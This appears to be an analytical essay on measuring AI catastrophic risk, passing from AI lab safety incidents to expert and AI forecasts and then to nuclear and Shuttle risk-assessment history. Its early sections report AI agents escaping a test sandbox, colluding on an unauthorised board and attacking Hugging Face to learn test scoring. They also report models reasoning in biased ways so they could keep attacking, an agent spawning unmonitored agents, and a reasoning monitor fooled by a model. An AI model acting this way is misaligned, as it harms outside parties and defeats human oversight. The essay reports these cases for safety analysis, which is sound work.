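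This is good evidence that misuse was not common, but its strength depends on whether we count exchanges or people. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 133 million exchanges gives an upper bound of about 1 in 44 million. But an attacker is a person, and finding no attackers among 50,000 people gives an upper bound of only about 1 in 17,000, even if the search would have caught every one. Another 50,000 contractors could therefore include up to three attackers on average, and a single attacker may be enough for a biological weapon.

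Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it retroactively raised the February rating from "very low" to "low", chiefly because the discovery made other unknown gaps seem more likely. thezvi agrees that unknown gaps are the right thing to worry about. The correction shows that Anthropic's own staff can come to regard a published rating as too low, and that the first rating made little allowance for safeguards that weren't running.

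A smaller failure occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

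An incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic's search in July. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

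METR investigated alongside Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

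OpenAI had no periodic risk rating for the incident to change. Two assumptions that any developer might make failed in this case. One was that a test environment will contain the agents in it, and the other was that staff who see a warning sign will act on it. As Casar points out, OpenAI acknowledges in its report that one of its teams had seen the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but that nobody escalated it.

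Anthropic claimed in August that reviewers would notice a misaligned model's attempts in time to repair the damage. At OpenAI, people did notice, but that did not change the outcome. An estimate of how often monitoring prevents harm therefore has to include the chance that someone who notices a problem understands it and has the authority to stop it.

Automated monitoring has a related weakness. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents to see which of its current safeguards would have stopped them. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a new monitor that reviews the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model had concluded in its written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted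 that conclusion. Safeguards of this kind can therefore fail in the same cases where the model's judgement fails.

### Configuration errors or signs of misalignment?

In its July disclosure, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they were offline and should capture the flag, so they had some reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* has a similar emphasis. All four incidents occurred in environments built by one partner, which points to a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent failures by models.

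By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

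The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company and had assumed that it was allowed to attack it, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

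These experiments also weaken the case for July's optimism. When researchers reran the internal model from various points in its transcript, it kept attacking in most cases, so its decision to stop may have been luck. METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers the automation of AI research and is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

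Both explanations can be true, because each incident needed an open connection and a model that was willing to use it:

rate of breaches = chance of an open connection × chance that the model attacks if there is one

Better isolation reduces the first factor, and better training reduces the second. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. At that rate, the second factor is still too large for a developer to blame configuration alone. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems.

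Whether the incidents count towards the August rating also depends on which explanation is accepted. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, so if the models were misinformed, the breaches fall largely outside the risk that the misalignment section measures. If the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, the breaches are cases of known misalignment, for which Anthropic had rated the expected harm as low. In September, a month after publishing the rating, Anthropic said that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such failures can be, which is one of the factors in its formula.

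### From an incident to a probability

A single incident can disprove an assumption such as "these tests are offline" or "the filters run on all outside traffic". It is much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, which depends on further steps that the incident didn't reach.

Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance of an unnoticed breach in a given year and a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a breach leads to a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then one in a million. If the developer discovers that breaches happen every year, the first estimate rises to nearly 100% and the yearly risk rises about a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000. Someone could reasonably call both risks "very low". An incident can therefore show that a developer was badly wrong about its safeguards without showing that the overall risk is high.

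The four breaches provide almost no information about the chance that a breach leads to a catastrophe. If each had an independent chance *q* of doing so, and none did, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on *q* of about 53%. Nobody thinks *q* is anywhere near that high, but the reasons for a lower estimate have to come from analyzing what the models could have done next.

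The breaches are also hard to relate to the August report because none of its threat models covers cyberattacks as such. thezvi finds that omission odd, though he understands the argument that such attacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own.

### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event in which some safeguards failed but others, or luck, prevented serious harm. METR (2026) used the term for its own two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems. Neither did much damage, but METR responded by spending more on security. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a developer can learn from them sooner. The nuclear industry has a formal method, called precursor analysis, for estimating risk from near misses.

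The August report includes several incidents from Anthropic's internal work. In one that thezvi describes, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored and could act without asking permission. Staff found out because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. An agent that avoided such an obvious mistake might have kept working unobserved.

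Anthropic reports another kind of failure as a rate. Repeated errors in its training process exposed models' written reasoning to the system that calculates rewards. That reasoning is useful for monitoring only if training doesn't teach the model to make it look good. Anthropic estimates that the errors affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Readers can compare these rates across models, which they can't do with anecdotes. But thezvi treats them as lower bounds, because Anthropic had previously believed the problem was almost solved and then found more of it.

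A count of near misses must be divided by the number of runs before it can show a trend. In an invented example, a developer records 12 near misses in 10 million runs one year and 30 in 50 million runs the next. The count has more than doubled, but the rate has halved, from 1.2 to 0.6 per million. The developer also needs to know what share of near misses it catches. If it caught 80% in the first year and 20% in the second, the true rates were about 1.5 and 3 per million, so near misses became twice as frequent even though the recorded rate fell.

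That share is often low or unknown. According to thezvi, one stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it discarded most of the genuine ones. The search of 481 million transcripts found all four breaches that Anthropic already knew about, but by the same arithmetic as for *q*, a search that misses 53% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of the share the search misses.

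Each regular report could give the number of incidents at each severity level during the period it covers, the number of runs in which one could have happened, the share of planted cases that monitoring caught, and the time from each incident to its discovery. Readers could then compare successive reports to see whether a developer was getting better at preventing failures or only at finding them. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, and said that the company's reply didn't address the question. Anthropic has since promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

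Public registers can't fill the gap. The entry on the July breaches in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) bases its classification on a news article. A register built this way can include only incidents that have become public, not the runs in which nothing went wrong. It may also make the developers that search hardest look the worst. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguard failures, and a rival with no entries may not have looked for such failures.

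## Forecasts of catastrophe by experts and by AI models

No safeguard failure has ended in catastrophe, so counts of incidents can't show how likely one is to do so. The alternative is to ask people or AI models for a probability. These forecasts include a number, a date and a defined harm, all of which Anthropic's ratings lack. But the best-known forecasts range from 0.3% to more than 20% for roughly the same five years.

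The lowest figure comes from LEAP, a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey of May and June 2026. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate predictions on geopolitical questions. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard launched in September on which four AI models answer similar questions.

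The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

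| Forecast | What respondents had to predict | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills, within five years, over a tenth of everyone who was alive when those years began | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Median expert: 0.3%, 2% and 5% |
| LEAP, smaller harm (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Medians: experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
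| AIRO (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI is the proximate cause of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Median of four models: 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% |
| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | Harm from each of 24 AI risks reaches the "catastrophic" level, such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or global democratic collapse | September 2025 to September 2030 | Mean at least 10% for 18 risks if current practices continue, and above 10% for five with "pragmatic" mitigations |

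### Why 0.3% and 10% can both be sincere answers

The periods are nearly the same, so they explain much less of the gap than the definitions do. Ten per cent of the world's population is over 800 million people, about 800 times the death toll that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study. Respondents in that study could also choose the top level for financial or political harm without any deaths.

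Answers to LEAP's second question show how much the threshold for harm can change a forecast. The median expert gave the smaller harm a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, compared with the same panel's 0.3% for the larger harm. The 15% is only a rough estimate, because medians don't multiply exactly.

It probably isn't the only cause. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is far higher than LEAP's 50 and its monetary threshold is the same, yet its experts gave 21.5% to a single category, AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Intangible harms may account for some of that estimate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that an authoritarian regime nobody can remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

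The definition also leaves unclear which financial losses count. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. On that path, cumulative losses would pass $100 billion before 2030. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on whether losses are added together over the period and how much of the crime would have happened without AI. Prediction markets have a similar problem. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares such markets, and one reader asked whether damage would include the fall in technology shares after the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular, which the reader put at around $1 trillion. The rules of two market questions didn't exclude it.

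The choice of respondents matters too. Some of the Delphi experts nominated themselves, and 163 of the 826 invitees whom the researchers could track completed the survey. Experts rated only risks within their declared expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk and specialise in the risk they rate may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Earlier research found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, but LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller harm a higher probability than its experts did.

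Finally, LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. If nine people answer 0.3% and one answers 50%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 5.3%. Three members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of an accidental biological or chemical disaster at 0.8%, 2% and 10%. Samotsvety (2024) combined these with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest answer, and published 2.6%. The ordinary mean is 4.3%. The Delphi format may also have pushed answers up, because respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, and people doing that are more likely to put 2 or 5 points on the top level than 0.3.

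Nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions in both formats, so exactly how much each cause contributes is unknown. The estimates for the 18 risks also can't be combined into one figure, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together.

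### What the AI forecasters add

AIRO's definition is close to LEAP's, so their results are easier to compare. The models and the experts nearly agree for 2030, but for 2050 the models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is three times the experts'. For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2050, the models give 8.5% and the experts 4.2%. Almost all of that difference comes from AI, since subtracting the AI figures leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts.

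The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for Astra. The other two models averaged 6%, which is also the median of all four, so Opus 5 was well below the rest.

The four models' forecasts are not independent. The models learned from much of the same text, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each one searches the web before it answers, so they may well read LEAP's published forecasts. They are also forecasting harm from systems like themselves. If a model had strong covert capabilities, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe would be among its least trustworthy forecasts.

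### Forecasts that depend on abilities and safeguards

A plain forecast for 2030 averages over many possible futures, some with fast progress and strict safeguards, others with neither. The author of a risk report doesn't need that average. The developer knows roughly what its current models can do and which safeguards it uses, and wants the probability of harm given those facts. A conditional forecast supplies this:

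P(harm | abilities, safeguards)

LEAP asked for forecasts of its larger catastrophe conditional on AI progress by 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert gives 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The 0.3% figure therefore doesn't show the large disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

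It is less clear how likely respondents thought each scenario was. They predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best description of progress, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected that someone who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose rapid progress and someone who sees a 30% chance that all of them will should both answer 30. The institute agreed to correct part of its wording.

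The institute's 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, comes closer to what a risk report needs. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave these answers:

- 0.3% as a baseline;
- 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems;
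- 0.4% if a model could do that, but developers protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders.

By these figures, the ability raises the annual risk of an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 1.1 of those points. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum for it to be counted, the 1.2-point increase would mean 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

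Most of the experts did not expect a model to reach that level before 2030, but testing in spring 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had. Because the forecasts were conditional, readers could switch from the first answer to the second, whereas an unconditional forecast would have been out of date immediately. The third answer applies only where the safeguards are running, and they did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months.

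The experts misjudged when an ability would arrive, so they may also have misjudged what it will lead to. The trial with 153 novices suggests that success on a written test is weak evidence of success in a laboratory. A conditional forecast also doesn't necessarily measure a safeguard's effect. For example, governments might require DNA screening only after a near miss, and a world that has had one may be more dangerous in other ways. To isolate the safeguard's effect, whoever writes the question has to tell forecasters to hold everything else fixed.

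### From the whole world to one company

The institute also describes a much-quoted estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. For comparison, a forecasting tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

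Amodei's 25% estimate is consistent with the "low" ratings in his company's risk reports. His estimate covers all developers and future models over several decades, while each report covers only one company's existing models. The worldwide risk could be high even if every current model is safe, if the danger comes from later models.

AIRO's forecasts suggest that most of the risk comes after the first 12 months. The models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe are 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, so the average yearly risk after the first year is about 14 times as high as in the first. The 12-month figure is the relevant one for a report that a developer renews every three to six months.

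To turn it into one company's share, somebody would need the company's share of the relevant use and the rate at which its models cause serious failures, compared with everyone else's. In an invented example, a company has 20% of the use and half the failure rate of its rivals:

share of risk = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 11%

Eleven per cent of 0.01% is about 1 in 90,000 for the year. If three-quarters of would-be attackers would switch to a rival's model, the marginal risk from misuse is a quarter of that, or about 1 in 360,000.

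A company knows its own usage but not its rivals', and nobody has good figures for the relative failure rates. When several companies contribute to one catastrophe, their shares add up to more than 100%. Sabotage is even harder to assign, because a flaw that a model plants this year could cause harm in 2032, when the model is no longer in use. A developer could avoid most of this arithmetic by showing independent forecasters its safeguards and test results and asking them directly about its own models.

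### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

Here *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A related test checks calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen.

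Both tests work badly for rare events. If two people put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% and 0.3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.000009, which both look excellent. That outcome would favour the lower forecast by only 99.7 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1. Only the catastrophe itself would separate the forecasts clearly, favouring the higher one by about 33 to 1.

Waiting longer helps surprisingly little. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of a century without the event is

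0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

At 0.1% a year it is about 90%. A hundred quiet years would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1.

The Delphi forecasts are easier to test because there are many of them and the probabilities are high. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance, the expected number of catastrophes by September 2030 is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are correlated. If none occurred, that would be evidence against the forecasts, though not strong evidence if the risks tend to occur together. Scorers would first have to agree on what counts as "global democratic collapse".

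### Indicators that can be scored sooner

Forecasters can also predict earlier events that would change their estimate of the catastrophe. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find such events, in which experts build simplified networks of linked questions about AI risk. A good question is one whose answer would move the final probability a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives a certain warning sign a 20% chance by next year, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is

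0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%

Within a year, the forecaster has a score for the 20% forecast and a new estimate of the chance of catastrophe, either 3% or 0.5%. The score doesn't test the 3% or the 0.5%, which still rest on judgement. But if the warning signs repeatedly surprise a forecaster, there is less reason to trust their estimates of catastrophic risk.

AIRO's models forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, will be 176 on 10 March 2027. If the score instead falls in the top quarter of each model's forecast range, their forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by about 42%. LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government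 suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because both models had already been released.

A developer could do the same in its risk reports by forecasting, for instance, how many unauthorised actions its monitors will confirm before the next report. Each report would then include a score for the previous report's forecasts.

The record so far suggests that experts underestimate how fast AI progresses. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute interprets recent benchmark results as a sign that the median expert's forecasts of progress are substantially too low. Experts have also revised their views upward. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share who think AI will most likely rank as the "technology of the century"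 grew from 38% to 53% among those who answered both the first and eighth surveys. If progress is faster than the experts assumed, their conditional answers imply that 0.3% is too low.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-4 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131 on ForecastBench, its standing test of forecasting ability, and that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. By July 2026, a model had matched the superforecasters. These results are good evidence of how well models forecast questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, but they are little evidence of whether a model can tell 0.01% from 0.1%, since confusing the two barely changes a Brier score. By the rule of three, a forecaster would need to make 30,000 predictions of 0.01%, and see none of the events happen, to show with 95% confidence that such events are as rare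 as claimed.

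## How numerical risk estimates fared in nuclear power and spaceflight

Nobody can yet check a 0.01% forecast of an AI catastrophe against experience, but engineers estimated the probability of similarly rare disasters for nuclear reactors in the 1970s and for the Space Shuttle in the 1980s, and decades of operation have since tested those estimates. The most careful estimate for reactors was too low by a factor of about four to ten. Shuttle managers relied on judgement instead of a detailed analysis, and their estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

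### Multiplying along an event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of the parts involved. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

Analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initiating event and branches as each safety system works or fails. In a hypothetical reactor, the pumps that normally supply cooling water stop once every two years. Pressure then rises, and a relief valve opens to release it. One time in 50, the valve sticks open and coolant escapes. Emergency cooling has to replace the lost coolant, and it fails one time in 10,000.

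| Relief valve | Emergency cooling | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes | Not needed | 0.5 × 0.98 | 0.49 | Safe shutdown |
| Sticks open | Works | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9999 | About 0.01 | Coolant lost, core intact |
| Sticks open | Fails | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.0001 | 0.000001 | Core damage |

Nobody could observe an event that happens once in a million years, but engineers can count how often valves and pumps fail.

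The figure for emergency cooling comes from a fault tree, in which analysts work backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose there are two emergency pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. But a single cause can disable both pumps, which is called a common-cause failure. Bartel's example is staff maintaining both pumps incorrectly. If such a mistake disables both pumps one time in 1,000, core damage becomes eleven times as frequent.

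In the mid-1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC recognised that common-cause failures could account for the error and didn't publish the work.

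### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he planned to use fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data to add up countless chains of component failures. His team of more than 50 people studied two reactors. The NRC, which had since taken over regulation from the AEC, published the result in October 1975 as WASH-1400. The team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

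The NRC promoted the study with much bolder claims. In a press release, it put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

In September 1978, the Lewis group praised the method and found that the study had made reactor safety analysis more rational, but it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the margins of error on those probabilities, because the data were thin, the analysts couldn't quantify common-cause failures and some of the statistics were questionable. It also found that the executive summary gave readers misplaced confidence, and that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some valid criticism.

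In January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment*. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The normal pumps stopped, and the backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened and stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. The instruments misled the operators into turning off pumps they needed.

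This accident shows why analysts can't simply multiply the probabilities in an event tree as if the failures were independent. The stuck valve made emergency cooling more likely to fail, because the operators misunderstood what was happening. If operators in the invented reactor turned off the cooling in one of every ten such cases, the core would be damaged about once in 1,000 years instead of once in a million years.

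Rasmussen's team had not foreseen that operators would turn off the pumps, and had analysed a different design of reactor. But it had warned that small leaks of coolant mattered more than people thought, when safety work focused on large pipe breaks. It had also correctly predicted that the containment building would hold after severe core damage. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes the team's discredited study as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

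Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years with the worldwide record. They counted three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, which is four times the estimated rate. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate.

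Three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more in that time would still be about 4%. Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately raises the total to five, or 1 in 3,000. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. By their count, known risks caused one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the original estimate. Most of the error therefore came from what the analysts had left out of their model, although their study was never meant to cover reactors outside the United States.

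### Numerical goals and accident precursors

In 1986, the NRC set numerical safety goals, including that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. In 1990, it published new assessments of five plants, based on 15 more years of data. Their results were similar to those of WASH-1400, with somewhat lower risks. Its 1995 policy statement called for more use of PRA alongside engineering rules and multiple layers of protection, so a low number alone couldn't justify removing a safeguard.

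Analysts can also use a plant's risk model to judge how serious an actual fault was. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American nonprofit, gives the example of staff discovering that an emergency pump has been broken for some time. Accident-precursor analysis uses this idea to estimate how close an event or fault came to causing an accident.

Suppose one of the two pumps in the invented reactor was broken for six months. Leaving common causes aside, the chance of core damage during that time was

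0.25 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00005

The 0.25 is the expected number of times that the normal pumps stop in six months, and the 0.01 is the chance that the remaining emergency pump fails. The result is 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 2 million when both emergency pumps are available. Analysts can add up such figures across many plants to estimate how often accidents will happen, without waiting for one. The method depends on rules that require operators to report faults such as broken pumps.

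### Shuttle estimates before and after the accidents

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

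Existing records supported the engineers' estimates. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets as boosters, and of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for improvements since the early designs and thought careful inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the history of the lower figures. Consultants working on a NASA safety study found that comparable boosters had failed between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the study used "engineering judgment" to substitute 1 in 1,000, then considered 1 in 10,000. A second team, working for the Air Force, found no quantitative justification for the substitution and put the rate at around 1 in 100. In its own 1985 analysis, NASA rated the chance of a fracture in a booster's casing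 or joints as "remote", which a table defined as 1 in 100,000. NASA's chief engineer later gave the same figure for the Shuttle's actual risk and called it "our design objective".

The figure was therefore partly a verbal rating converted into a number and partly a target, though it looked like an estimate. If an AI developer attached a number to "very low" in the same way, readers would learn what the developer meant by the phrase but nothing more about the risk.

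NASA also misread its near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, and NASA took each safe landing as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. In one case the erosion went a third as deep as a cut that had made a seal fail in a test, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. Nuclear analysts would have treated each eroded seal as a reason to raise the estimated risk.

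NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. If the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

After both accidents, NASA used its improved risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights, and got about 1 in 12 for the first flight. An earlier press account, relayed by Pearlman (2011), gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights. Both figures are consistent with the 24 flights without a loss before Challenger, which give a 95% upper bound of about 12%, or 1 in 8, on the risk per flight.

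Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main sources. It then fell in steps after the accidents. But Benjamin and colleagues report that a change in how NASA applied foam to the fuel tank increased the total risk by about 80%, because more debris struck the Shuttle. They also estimate that a detailed PRA just before the Challenger flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, which would still have been far more accurate than management's figure.

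NASA's later model put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues note in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that this agrees with the two losses in the first 129 flights. The agreement is weak evidence for the model, because its builders already knew about both accidents and had included the improvements that followed.

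### What made these estimates checkable

Rasmussen's team published its inputs as well as its conclusions. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* has separate appendices for failure data and for common-cause failures, so a critic could dispute a valve's failure rate without rejecting the whole study. Another appendix is the *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The Lewis group still had trouble following the reasoning from one part of the study to another.

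NASA had much less to publish. An early analysis put the chance of landing astronauts on the moon and returning them safely at less than 5%. The agency's head feared the damage this number could do and stopped the work. NASA then avoided numerical risk assessment, so it didn't collect the data it would have needed for one. For example, Shuttle components had no meters to record how long they had run.

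Reviewers could also talk to people. The Lewis group spent a year on its review and heard from a wide range of experts. Feynman interviewed engineers as well as managers and found that their estimates differed a thousandfold, a disagreement he would have missed if he had read only an official safety analysis.

Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle stayed recognisably the same for long enough to build up an operating record. NASA flew the Shuttle for 30 years, and reactors run for decades.

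### Does the method transfer to AI?

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that it can with some changes. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace the causal chains that could lead from each one to harm, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. They place likelihoods in broad bands instead of giving exact figures. The basic formula has the same structure as a path through an event tree:

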